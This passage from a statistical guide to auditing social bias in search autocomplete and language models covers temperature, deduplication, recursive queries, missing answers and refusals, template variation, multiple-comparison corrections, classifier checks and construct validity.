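The sum in the denominator covers all the possible words. Lower temperatures make likely words likelier, which can change the gap between groups. In this invented example, the model can complete "Older women are" and "Older men are" only with "lonely" or "wise":

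| Temperature | "Lonely", older women | "Lonely", older men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| 0.7 | 57% | 43% | 14 points |
| 0.2 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

At a temperature of 0, the software always chooses the most likely word, so a modest difference in probability can become an all-or-nothing difference in the output. This setting can also hide a large difference. If the probability of "lonely" were 95% for older women and 55% for older men, both groups would get "lonely" every time, and the 40-point gap would not appear in the results.

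A temperature of 0 makes an audit easier to repeat, but it shows only the most likely completion. To measure how often a model says something unfavourable about each group, the auditor needs a higher temperature and several samples per prompt. DisinfoLab, which reports that GPT-3's default temperature was 0.7, ran every prompt more than once and averaged about six completions per prompt. The auditor should choose the number of samples beforehand and use the same number for every group. Otherwise it is easy to stop sampling one group as soon as a shocking completion appears. Some companies don't let users set the temperature, so an auditor testing their models can only report this and take more samples.

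### What removing duplicates hides

Repeated runs produce many copies of the same suggestion. Most of the search audits described earlier removed the duplicates, which discarded information about how often people would see each suggestion. As Bonart and colleagues point out, counting each suggestion once gives the same weight to one that appeared on a single day as to one that appeared for months.

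For example, suppose an auditor records the top suggestion about two groups on ten days:

| Suggestion | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| "lonely" | 9 days | 1 day |
| "tall" | 1 day | 9 days |

Removing duplicates changes the share of unfavourable suggestions from 90% for group A and 10% for group B to 50% for both, because each group is left with two suggestions, one of them unfavourable.

Haak and Schaer, in *Perception-Aware Bias Detection for Query Suggestions*, note that people perceive suggestions only briefly, so they developed measures that account for how often a suggestion appears and how high it is on the list. A plain count gives "lonely" the same weight for two groups even if it is listed first for one and tenth for the other.

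Keeping every copy of a repeated suggestion also creates a problem, because 15 runs of one query are not 15 independent pieces of evidence. If the same suggestion appears in every run, the auditor has mostly learned that it is stable. A good compromise is to save every result with its query, date, location and position, then average the runs of each query before comparing groups. The auditor can remove duplicates later to make a list of stereotypes.

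### Fixed queries and recursive queries

In recursive querying, a researcher uses a search engine's suggestions as new queries instead of writing all the queries in advance. The researcher enters a starting query, collects up to ten suggestions, enters each of those, and continues to a chosen depth. The results form a tree with the starting query as its root. Robertson and colleagues introduced this method for autocomplete in *Auditing autocomplete* (2019), using the *suggests* package.

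This finds suggestions that a fixed list would miss, including ones that a user would see only after several searches. But the tree can drift off topic. In the package's instructions, a tree that starts from "abortion" leads to *Unplanned*, a film about an abortion clinic, and then to the query "cast of unplanned wedding".

*Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation* (Haak and Schaer, 2022) applied the method to the names of 55 leading German politicians. Haak and Schaer also added each letter of the alphabet to the starting query, so the first level could have (1 + 26) × 10 = 270 suggestions. They went down eight levels, then cut off branches that no longer contained the politician's name. They had to drop one politician, Gerd Müller, because most of the suggestions were about a footballer with the same name.

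A larger share of the suggestions about women than about men concerned politics or economics. Haak and Schaer describe this as the opposite of what earlier audits had found with top-level suggestions. That description doesn't quite match the results of Bonart and colleagues, who found 2.4 percentage points fewer personal suggestions for men but no significant gender difference in political suggestions.

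The deeper suggestions may still explain why the two audits' results differ, but the audits also differed in other ways. Haak and Schaer studied 55 leading politicians in 2022 and included phrases, while Bonart and colleagues studied 629 members of parliament in 2017 and analysed only single words. Haak and Schaer's result for political suggestions could also be due to chance, because it was only just significant (p = 0.045) and they tested several characteristics and topics. Running both methods on the same names on the same day would give a much clearer answer.

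The main weakness of recursive querying for comparing groups is that the auditor no longer controls the wording. After the first step, each group has its own queries, and often a different number of them. Haak and Schaer's trees contained from 48 to 800 different suggestions per politician. If a search engine blocks the first query about a group, that group's tree ends immediately, while another group could have 10 suggestions at the first level and 100 at the second.

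Recursive querying is better for discovering what to ask. An auditor could use it to find topics that come up often, turn them into templates, and run those for every group. Ideally, the auditor would explore with groups outside the main comparison, or at least explore every group equally. If all the templates came from suggestions about older women, the final grid would contain the topics most typical of older women and might miss stereotypes about older men.

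### Why an answer may be missing

Suppression and low demand are not the only explanations for an empty suggestion box. The label may be unfamiliar, or the auditor's program may have failed to collect suggestions that were there. Different checks help to tell these causes apart:

| Possible cause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Suppression | Another search engine completes the query, and this one completes harmless queries with the same label |
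| Low demand | Equally rare queries about harmless topics also get nothing |
| Unfamiliar label | A better-known name for the same group gets suggestions |
| Technical fault | Suggestions appear when the auditor tries again or waits longer |

None of these checks is conclusive. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, Google suggested "Lying Ted" to people who typed "lying", but not "Crooked Hillary" to people who typed "crooked". According to Search Engine Land's *Google says it’s not deliberately filtering “Crooked Hillary” suggested search*, the company denied deliberately favouring Hillary Clinton. An outsider could see that the suggestion was missing but could not tell why it was missing.

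Many related queries give better evidence than one. For the Tow Center's *Autocompletions on Google and Bing*, a researcher sent the two search engines hundreds of queries about sex and violence to find out what they blocked. If nearly all the queries about a sensitive topic return nothing while similar queries about other topics work, suppression is the most likely explanation.

#### The queries that DisinfoLab left out

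Google suggested completions for "can women" but not for "can black women". DisinfoLab concluded that Google was blocking most queries that combined two identities because each identity could lead to harmful stereotypes.

This is plausible, but low demand could have the same effect, since longer queries are usually rarer. A few extra queries would have helped test these explanations. If "can tall women" had returned suggestions although fewer people search for it, low demand would be a poor explanation. If "black women hairstyles" had returned suggestions, Google could not have been blocking every query that contained "black women", though it might still have blocked the combination with "can".

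Leaving these groups out of the comparison with GPT-3 kept the two sets of completions equal in size, but the overall results therefore give no information about Black women. The missing groups are also not random. If Google blocks the queries it considers most likely to cause harm, dropping them removes the cases in which its moderation has the most effect. DisinfoLab could have kept "can black women" in the list, recorded zero suggestions for Google and reported GPT-3's completions separately.

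Showing no suggestions also isn't necessarily good for the group. DisinfoLab mentions that in 2014 bisexual advocates complained that Google wouldn't autocomplete the word "bisexual", which made it harder for people to find information. An auditor who counts only offensive suggestions would give Google the best possible score for this word.

### Three ways to count missing answers

When a query returns nothing for one group, the auditor has to decide what to divide by. In this invented example, four templates have room for ten suggestions each, so each group has 40 places:

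| Templates | Group A: negative / all suggestions | Group B: negative / all suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Three that return suggestions for both groups | 6 / 30 | 9 / 30 |
| One that returns suggestions only for group A | 6 / 8 | 0 / 0 |
| All four | 12 / 38 | 9 / 30 |

The same results give three different comparisons:

| Calculation | Group A | Group B | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per suggestion | 12 / 38 = 31.6% | 9 / 30 = 30.0% | How negative the suggestions are when there are any |
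| Per suggestion, shared templates only | 6 / 30 = 20.0% | 9 / 30 = 30.0% | How the groups compare on questions that work for both |
| Per available place | 12 / 40 = 30.0% | 9 / 40 = 22.5% | How many negative suggestions a user would see after entering all four queries |

Group A looks slightly worse in the first calculation only because its total includes a harsh template for which group B has no results. On the three templates they share, group B does worse by ten points. Group A again does worse when negative suggestions are counted per available place, because someone who entered all four queries would see 12 negative suggestions about group A and nine about group B.

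The shared templates give the fairest comparison of how the system portrays the two groups, because both groups have the same mix of questions. But they leave out the effect of any blocking, so the figure per available place is a better measure of what users see. The simple figure per suggestion is the hardest to interpret, although most people would probably calculate it first.

None of the three shows what the search engine would have suggested about group B without blocking. If it had filled group B's ten empty places, between 9 and 19 of the 40 suggestions could have been negative, or 22.5% to 47.5%. Filling group A's two empty places in the same way gives a range of 30% to 35%. The ranges overlap, so the data can't show which group would have had the higher share of negative suggestions.

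The way auditors count missing answers has changed results in real audits. Kayser-Bril (2020), in *Ten years on, search auto-complete still suggests slander and disinformation*, sent 1,117 queries to four search engines, and only 762 of them returned any suggestions. Bing returned relatively few slanderous suggestions across all the queries, but more than Google among the queries that returned suggestions. Kayser-Bril thinks Bing may have responded so slowly that some suggestions never appeared in the browser, so a technical fault could partly explain its good result.

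In the YouTube audit, the size of the gap between groups depends on whether ethnic humour is counted per suggestion or per query. Of the suggestions that Ha and colleagues sorted by theme, 17 of the 28 about Asian people (61%) were ethnic humour, compared with 6 of the 98 about white people (6%), a tenfold difference. But each group had 84 queries, so there were about 20 ethnic humour suggestions per 100 queries for Asian people and 7 for white people, a difference of less than three times. The share of suggestions shows how far ethnic humour dominates what is suggested about each group, while the rate per query shows how many such suggestions the same set of queries brings up.

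#### Refusals

A language model's refusals raise the same problem. Suppose an auditor sends a model 100 prompts about each of two groups, with one sample per prompt. The model refuses 10 prompts about group A and 60 about group B, including the same 10:

| Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable, per answer | 27 / 90 = 30% | 8 / 40 = 20% |
| Unfavourable, per answer, on prompts answered for both | 8 / 40 = 20% | 8 / 40 = 20% |
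| Unfavourable, per prompt | 27 / 100 = 27% | 8 / 100 = 8% |

When the model answers the same prompt about both groups, it is equally unfavourable to them. The difference in unfavourable answers comes from 50 prompts that it answers only for group A, 19 of them unfavourably. An auditor who reported only the first row might conclude that the model's answers are more hostile to group A, but the clearest difference is in which prompts it refuses.

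Group B looks better when the figure is calculated per prompt, but this calculation counts refusals as harmless. If some of the 60 refused prompts were ordinary questions about health or the law, the model was less helpful to people asking about group B. The auditor should report the refusal rate alongside the unfavourable rate and check how many of the refused prompts could have been answered harmlessly.

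When each prompt is sampled several times, a model may refuse some samples and answer others. If it refuses one of ten samples about group A and six of ten about group B, the prompt still counts as shared, with nine answers for group A and four for group B. The auditor can calculate the unfavourable share for each group on that prompt, then average across prompts, giving each prompt equal weight. A prompt with only one or two answers gives a very rough estimate, so it is sensible to set a minimum number of answers in advance.

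Audits also need a rule for unusable answers. DisinfoLab found a gap of 13.7 percentage points between GPT-3's and Google's negative rates. That figure counts all completions, including the ones that were incoherent or unrelated to the group, which were about 3.5% of GPT-3's and 8.7% of Google's. Without them, the negative rates are 45.4% for GPT-3 and 33.0% for Google, and the gap falls to 12.4 points. The conclusion stays the same here, but the correction could matter more for a label with a second meaning, such as "Russian".

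## Calculating a group difference when the wording also varies

Suppose an auditor has decided how to treat missing answers and has collected 500 completions about older men and 500 about older women from each of five templates. In this invented example, the unfavourable shares are:

| Template | Older men | Older women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why are [group] so… | 40% | 52% | +12 points |
| Should [group]… | 35% | 44% | +9 points |
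| Are [group]… | 28% | 25% | −3 points |
| [Group] are… | 27% | 31% | +4 points |
| Can [group]… | 20% | 18% | −2 points |
| Average | 30% | 34% | +4 points |

The auditor could pool the 2,500 completions for each group and compare 30% with 34%. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the difference, is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 2,500 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 2,500) = 0.013, or 1.3 points. The 95% interval for the 4-point difference is about 1.4 to 6.6 points, so the system's completions seem to be harsher about older women.

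This calculation treats every completion as a separate piece of evidence. But 500 completions of "Why are older women so…" show only how the system handles that query, and another 5,000 would not show how it handles "Can older women…". The auditor has only five pieces of evidence for a conclusion about queries in general. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* makes the same point about the pictures and words used in brain-scanning studies. It notes that most researchers would doubt a study that compared five people with five others, yet many routinely use that few stimuli.

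### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

The psychologist Herbert Clark named this mistake in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, explain it with a thought experiment that Clark borrowed from a paper by Coleman. Two researchers want to know whether people do better with nouns or verbs on some task, when there is actually no difference. Each researcher picks a few nouns and verbs at random and tests many people on them. One picks easy nouns by chance and finds a significant advantage for nouns, while the other picks easy verbs and finds the opposite. Testing more people on the same words would make both researchers more confident in their false conclusions.

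Both researchers treated their words as a fixed effect, which assumes that their choice of words doesn't limit the conclusion. They should have treated the words as a random effect, a source of variation in the results, because another researcher could have chosen different words.

Ball and colleagues show that the same mistake is easy to make with a language model. They asked GPT-4 to count the mangoes in lists of 20 fruits. It was right 48.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 76.2% when the list came first. With 500 trials per wording, the usual margin of error is about 4 points, but it doesn't account for the 28-point difference between the wordings.

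Clark's solution, as Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) describe it, was to test separately whether a result held across people and across words, then combine the two tests. Later simulations by Forster and Dickinson in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that, in extreme cases, a test that ignored one source of variation gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. Clark's combined test was too conservative when the words varied little.

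An auditor can put both groups into the same template, an advantage over Coleman's researchers, who had to compare different words because they were comparing nouns with verbs.

### What cancels and what remains

A simple model shows how much this helps. It divides each result into five parts:

outcome = average + group effect + template effect + group-by-template interaction + sampling noise

| Part | Meaning | Estimate from the example |
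|---|---|---|
| Average | The unfavourable share across both groups and all templates | 32% |
| Group effect | How far a group is from the average across templates | +2 points for women, −2 for men |
| Template effect | How much harsher or milder a template is for both groups | +14 points for "Why are [group] so…" |
| Interaction | What a template adds for one group in particular | +4 points for women with "Why", −4 for men |
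| Sampling noise | Chance differences between repeated completions | Varies from one completion to the next |

Subtracting the men's result from the women's result for the same template removes the average and the template effect, because both groups share them:

gap = difference in group effects + difference in interactions + difference in noise

The 14 extra points that "Why" adds for every group therefore cancel out of the gap. Leaving noise aside, the 12-point gap for this template consists of a 4-point difference in group effects and an 8-point difference in interactions. The interaction doesn't cancel, because by definition it differs between the two groups.

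Whether the gap between groups changes with the wording depends partly on the scale. If a harsh template doubles the odds of an unfavourable completion for both groups, shares of 10% and 20% become 18% and 33%, and the gap grows from 10 points to 15. The difference in log odds stays the same, so some researchers analyse log odds instead of percentages.

The template effect also cancels only if both groups get the same wording. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) had Claude 2.0 make yes-or-no decisions in 70 scenarios, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario had 135 versions that varied age, gender and race, for 9,450 prompts in total. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) checked what appears to be the same set. In 91% of the groups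 of prompts that should have differed only in race, other words differed too. Random differences would tend to average out over 70 scenarios, but a difference that consistently accompanied one race could look like bias.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found a similar error in their own data for *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They gave five models job applications, loan files and medical cases that differed only in the person's name. In an extra test with reworded instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale because the Black names had ended up on different, weaker applications. On applications that the groups shared, the difference was 0.01 points.

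### Two intervals from the same data

With T templates and R completions per group from each template, the uncertainty in the average gap is:

variance of the average gap = 2I / T + 2N / (T × R)

Here I is the variance of the interaction and N is the variance of a single completion due to chance. Both are doubled because the gap involves two groups. Collecting more completions per template reduces only the noise term, so the auditor has to add templates to reduce the interaction term.

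The simplest way to allow for both is to calculate one gap per template and treat the gaps as the data. In the example they are +12, +9, −3, +4 and −2, with a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 6.6. The standard error is 6.6 / √5 = 2.95. With only five values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, so the interval runs from about −4.2 to 12.2 points.

The pooled interval of 1.4 to 6.6 is much narrower because it leaves out the interaction between group and wording. The five gaps have a variance of 43.5, and sampling noise explains only about 8.3 of that. The remaining four-fifths comes from the system treating the groups differently under different wordings.

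The narrower interval is valid only for claims about these five templates. That may be enough for a company whose product always sends one of five fixed prompts, or for an auditor comparing two versions of a model on the same list. The interval can support the conclusion that older women got more unfavourable completions on these five templates, but not that the system gives older women more unfavourable completions in general, because five other templates could easily give a different result.

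Collecting more data can make the mistake worse. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used language models to judge chatbot answers and calculated ordinary 95% intervals from one judge and one wording. With 2,000 comparisons, only 78% of the intervals contained the average result across all the judges and wordings. As the sample grew, the intervals narrowed around the result for that one judge and wording.

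An interval that includes zero doesn't show that the groups are treated equally. The interval from −4.2 to 12.2 also includes a gap of 12 points. To conclude that a gap is negligible, the auditor has to decide beforehand the largest gap that counts as negligible and show that the data rule out anything larger. Vohra and Ravikiran set this limit at 0.067 places when models ranked four candidates. For hiring, they could rule out a penalty larger than 0.052 places. For loans and medical cases, they could rule out only penalties above 0.132 and 0.232 places, respectively, so a gap larger than their limit remained possible.

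They also planted gaps of known size in the medical rankings to test whether their method would detect them. It measured a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller gap included zero. Template auditors could run the same test by relabelling a known share of one group's completions as unfavourable.

#### Mixed-effects models

When some templates have more usable completions than others, a mixed-effects model is more convenient than a simple average of gaps. It estimates the group difference and the variation between templates together. Tamkin and colleagues used one that let the effect of each demographic trait vary between scenarios. They also calculated the differences scenario by scenario, as in the example above, and got very similar estimates and error bars.

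The statistical model has to include the interaction between group and template, so that the group difference can vary with the wording. Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, used six templates to test whether masked language models link personality traits more strongly to men or women. Their statistical model lets some templates have higher scores than others, but it doesn't let the gender gap vary between templates. In a balanced comparison, differences in the templates' overall scores cancel out anyway, so the model omits the template variation that still affects the estimated gap.

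Results can vary widely between templates. For traits related to empathy, one model's score favoured men by 2.49 with templates that didn't contain the word "personality", but by only 0.07 with templates that did. The combined score was 0.99. Each template produced well over a thousand sentences on average, so the combined score can look very precise even though the two kinds of template gave such different results.

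*Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power* simulated data in which the true average effect was zero but the effect varied between clusters. Analyses that ignored this variation found a "significant" effect in roughly 20% to 50% of cases, instead of 5%. To let the group difference vary between templates, an auditor using R should write the template term as (1 + group | template) instead of (1 | template). *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives similar advice, except when there are too few data to fit the fuller model.

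### Are the templates a sample of anything?

The wider interval is calculated as if the five templates were drawn at random from a larger set, but the auditor made them up. The linguist Angus Grieve-Smith warns that statistical significance requires a representative sample. By that standard, neither interval supports a claim about queries in general.

Schuurman (2011) summarises a related objection that Raaijmakers and colleagues made to Clark's argument. Researchers often match their words carefully instead of picking them at random, and matching removes much of the bias that Clark described. Auditors match wording very closely when they use the same template for both groups. Matching addresses the template effect, but most of the uncertainty in the example comes from the interaction.

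Pooling has Grieve-Smith's problem too. An auditor who generalises from the pooled interval assumes that other wordings would give the same gap, and gaps ranging from −3 to +12 are evidence against that. The wider interval at least reflects how much the result depends on wording, though it isn't clear which other templates it covers.

It is better to define the larger set of templates and sample from it. For example, an auditor could list all 120 combinations of four verbs, three sentence forms and ten rewordings, then pick 40 at random, ten for each verb. The interval would then apply to all 120 templates. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan and colleagues similarly measure bias across a declared family of prompts. They note that weighting the prompts equally ensures broad coverage but doesn't reflect how often people use each one.

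Templates can also come from real text. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) took 98 sentences from hospital discharge summaries and caregivers' notes and put eight combinations of race and gender into each. Its results relate more clearly to medical writing than results from invented sentences would. By contrast, *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three types of prompt as a sample of all commonly used strategies, though three is a small number to generalize from.

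The choice of which wordings to include can matter more than how the auditor samples from them. Messing requires all the wordings to measure the same thing and specify the same answer format. On a test of general knowledge, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four such wordings, and wording explained 2.7% of the variance in the average score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off. Including it and marking those responses wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%.

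"Can [group]…" and "Should [group]…" don't belong in the same sample under Messing's rule, because they are different questions. The auditor should calculate a separate gap for each verb and estimate its uncertainty from several rewordings of that verb. The rewordings shouldn't be near-copies, because five variants of "Why are [group] so…" will probably give similar gaps and a misleadingly narrow interval.

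### How many templates?

If the interaction and noise are as large as in the example, the variance formula predicts how precise other designs would be:

| Templates | Completions per group, per template | Total per group | Width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 2,500 | ±8.2 points |
| 5 | 5,000 | 25,000 | ±7.5 points |
| 25 | 100 | 2,500 | ±3.6 points |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | ±3.1 points |

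Collecting ten times as many completions from the same five templates would barely narrow the interval, while spreading the original number of completions over 25 templates would cut its width by more than half. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 4 points, the auditor would need about 60 templates, with 50 completions per group for each template. Shrestha and colleagues report that studies of masked models commonly use two to five templates.

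In the audits that Gan and colleagues simulated, spreading the same 200 responses across more types of prompt reduced the average error from 10.63 points with one type to 6.28 with four and 3.80 with nine.

Auditors can choose the numbers with a small pilot study. Generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing, uses such a study to estimate how much each source contributes to the variation and then predict how reliable other designs would be. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses it to decide whether an audit of brand recommendations needs more repeated queries or more models. *Brittlebench* (2026) similarly divides the variation in test scores between questions, rewordings and repeated runs.

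These studies mostly analyse a model's overall score rather than the gap between groups, so a template auditor can't reuse their percentages. The percentages also depend on what is measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that prompts explained 36% of the variation in the originality of models' ideas, but only 4% of the variation in the number of ideas. The pilot should therefore use the same groups and measure as the main audit.

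A pilot with five templates is also too small to estimate the standard deviation of the gaps reliably. In the example, the estimate is 6.6 points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 19 points. Ten or more templates would give a better basis for planning.

### Reporting each template

The average across templates can hide the most useful result. In the example, the average gap is 4 points and not significant. But the gap has a 95% interval of about 6 to 18 points for "Why are [group] so…" and 3 to 15 for "Should [group]…", while the intervals for the other three templates include zero. The auditor therefore has good evidence that the system is harsher about older women when the query uses those two wordings.

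A published table should therefore show both groups' results for every template, with the number of completions and refusals. The auditor can also remove one template at a time and recalculate the average, as *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) did with its combinations of photo and occupation. Here the average ranges from 2.0 points without "Why" to 5.75 without "Are". It stays positive, so the direction doesn't depend on any single template, but the five templates may still not represent others.

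The same paper resampled whole templates to get its intervals. Resampling individual completions would repeat the original mistake by keeping the five templates fixed.

### Comparing many groups

Comparing many groups, like testing many templates, produces some significant differences by chance. Leidinger and Rogers's 171 groups form 14,535 pairs. If no two groups differed, about 727 pairs would still show a significant difference at the 5% level.

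The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. It makes even one false positive unlikely, but it can miss many real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its rank divided by the number of tests, times 0.05. The finding with the largest rank that passes is significant, and so are all those above it in the list. In this invented example there are five comparisons:

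| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Four results are significant without a correction for multiple comparisons, three with Benjamini–Hochberg and one with Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a broad search for groups to study further, but an auditor about to accuse a company over one particular group would do better with Bonferroni. *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations* (2026) used Bonferroni to compare recommendations for users of different dialects.

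Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons and used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to correct for multiple testing. In hiring, applicants with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with white names (interval 0.002 to 0.092). That difference would have been significant on its own, but none of the 36 comparisons was significant after the correction.

Neither correction fixes p-values calculated without accounting for the templates. Pooling the completions about older men and women gives a p-value of about 0.0024, which would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 20 comparisons. Testing the five template gaps instead gives a p-value of about 0.25, which isn't significant even without a correction.

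### Checking the classifier

Adding templates doesn't correct for a sentiment or toxicity classifier that reacts to the group's name. Suppose 30% of completions about each of two groups are truly unfavourable, and the classifier catches 80% of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless completions about group A and 12% of those about group B. It will report 27.5% for A and 32.4% for B, a gap of almost 5 points that comes entirely from the classifier. More data would make the estimate of this gap more precise but would not remove it.

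The most direct check is to score identical completions with the labels swapped, such as "Older women are stubborn" and "Older men are stubborn", and again with a neutral placeholder. Any consistent difference comes from the classifier. A label's effect on the score can also depend on the words around it, so the auditor should use completions from the audit and not just a few invented ones.

The auditor can also check the classifier by having people rate a sample of completions without seeing the group's name, then calculating the classifier's error rates for each group. This takes more work, since the auditor would need about 250 harmless completions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 12%.

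Phrasing a query as a question may also change the classifier's score. The auditor can test this by scoring the same content in both forms, as in "Why are older women so stubborn?" and "Older women are so stubborn". If questions add the same amount to every score, the addition cancels when the auditor compares average scores for two groups, but it may not when the auditor counts completions above a cut-off. For example, if questions add 0.1 and the cut-off is 0.5, a completion about one group might rise from 0.45 to 0.55 and cross it, while one about another group rises from 0.35 to 0.45 and stays below it. Scoring the completion without the query avoids some of this problem, although "stubborn" on its own gives a classifier little context.

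Language models that act as judges need the same checks, and they can also give different verdicts on the same question. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models 50 times which of two good answers was better. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's majority verdict. Rewording the judge's instructions changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

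Using several judge models can matter more than adding templates. Messing found that on a safety benchmark, differences between three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, while prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. An auditor who scores completions with a model should therefore pilot more than one judge and check whether the gap between the groups changes with the judge.

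## Whether template results match ordinary use

Suppose the auditor uses 60 templates, checks the classifier and finds that older women get 4 percentage points more unfavourable completions than older men. Even if this gap is stable, it only describes how the system responds to queries like those templates. Someone who searches for advice on hip pain, or asks a chatbot to write a speech for their grandmother's birthday, may never see such completions.

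### The objection and some replies

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, call many standard bias tests "trick tests" because researchers contrived them to bring out biased behaviour. They note that hardly any user would ask a model to guess whether a girl or a boy is better at maths from almost no information about them. Many template queries have the same problem. Few people are likely to type "Why are older women so…", and anyone who does is already asking for a trait.

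The mismatch between templates and ordinary use is greater for chatbots. A template may supply the first three words of a sentence about a social group, whereas someone who wants help with a cover letter sends a request. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes WildChat, a public collection of 1,039,785 conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, which range from casual questions to long professional tasks.

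Search engines show suggestions while the user is still typing, so an unfinished template can match ordinary use. A person typing "why are older women so prone to fractures" first types "why are older women so" and may see "lonely" or "bitter" suggested. By this standard, "Can older women…" is a realistic template because many practical questions start that way, while "Why are all older women so…" is less realistic because few people would need to type it as part of a longer query.

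Templates are an efficient way to study rare harms. If one conversation in 10,000 is about older women, and 1% of those contain a stereotype, a random sample of a million conversations would include about 100 on the subject and one stereotype, too few to compare with older men. An auditor can collect 500 template completions about each group in an afternoon. The completions show what a system produces when the subject comes up, but not how often it comes up.

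If the results change when an auditor reruns a fixed set of queries, the cause can't be that users are asking about different things, as it could be in real conversations.

These are good reasons to use templates for finding problems and comparing systems, but the 4-point gap is still not an estimate of what ordinary users see.

### What two templates measure

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) used this idea to examine four datasets of paired sentences used to test for stereotypes. They distinguish the construct, what researchers want to measure, from its operationalisation, the sentences and scores they use to measure it. The title comes from one dataset's item that is labelled as a test of racial stereotypes, although it opens with a sentence about liking Norwegian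 salmon.

Blodgett and colleagues checked 100 items of each type, or all 120 for the smallest dataset. The share in which they found no faults ranged from 0% for one part of the StereoSet dataset to 58% for Winogender. Templates easily avoid some of these faults, such as sentence pairs that differ in several words. Other faults can affect templates too, and these depend on what the auditor claims to measure.

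The query "Why are older women so…" is a valid test of which traits a search engine suggests when someone asks for a trait, but it can't show whether the engine stereotypes older women in general because it leaves out stereotypes about what they can or should do. Comparisons between groups can also mislead because, as Blodgett and colleagues note, writers seldom name dominant groups such as straight people.

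"Older women are…" can be completed without naming a trait, so it comes closer to showing what a system associates with the group by default. But some completions will be true statements, such as "more likely than older men to have osteoporosis". Blodgett and colleagues list true statements among the faults in stereotype tests, and a sentiment classifier may well score this example as negative. With a chat model, the result also depends on whether the auditor formats the prompt with the model's chat template.

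Blodgett and colleagues also consider consequential validity, which concerns what happens when people use the results. If a search company aimed for a low score on "Why are [group] so…", it could reach zero by blocking every suggestion, including the one about fractures.

### How people word their own searches

Template audits name the group in every query, but people often leave it out. In *Show me a "Male Nurse"!*, Kopeinik, Mara and colleagues (2023) showed people short texts that looked like search results and asked them to write a query that would find each one. The texts came in versions about women, men or people in general. For example, one text was about what enables some women, or some men, to become chief executives.

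In the main study, 214 British participants first read a neutral text about search engines. They mentioned gender in 86% of their queries for texts that went against a stereotype, but in only 43% of those for texts that fitted one:

| Topic | Text goes against the stereotype | Text fits the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically female, such as childcare | 87% | 52% |
| Stereotypically male, such as careers | 84% | 34% |

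Another 186 participants first read about bias in search engines, which made no difference to the overall gap.

Matching the wording of two queries therefore doesn't ensure that people use them equally often. On these figures, 84 of 100 people looking for material about women in a stereotypically male field would mention women, while only 34 of 100 looking for material about men would mention men. The other 66 would type something like "how to be a ceo" and see the suggestions for that query. An auditor comparing "Can female CEOs…" with "Can male CEOs…" should also include "Can CEOs…".

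The difference is probably smaller for most topics. Kopeinik and colleagues tested 15 texts in a pilot and kept the eight with the largest gaps for the main study. In the pilot, which had 224 American participants, the figures were 81% and 62%. Participants in both studies could also borrow words from the text in front of them, whereas people searching at home have no such text.

The queries look little like audit templates. The paper prints 16 examples, including "working mums and childcare" and "paternity leave", and none is about what women or men are like. But the texts were mostly about practical subjects, so they gave participants little reason to search for that.

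#### What users think of the suggestions

People may object to seeing stereotypes even if few search for them. Jhaver interviewed 20 regular search engine users for the study that Information Matters summarises. They broadly agreed that companies should remove at least plainly inappropriate suggestions, such as those leading to illegal content. Based on their own values, they also wanted other types removed, including fake news and stereotypes about identity groups.

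The people interviewed expected stricter moderation from search engines than from social media, but they also wanted access to diverse viewpoints and found it hard to say where moderation should stop. Many asked for the source of each suggestion and for tools to block or filter suggestions themselves. Twenty interviews can't show how common these opinions are, but they do suggest that audits that count stereotypes measure something users care about.

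### Template sentences and natural ones

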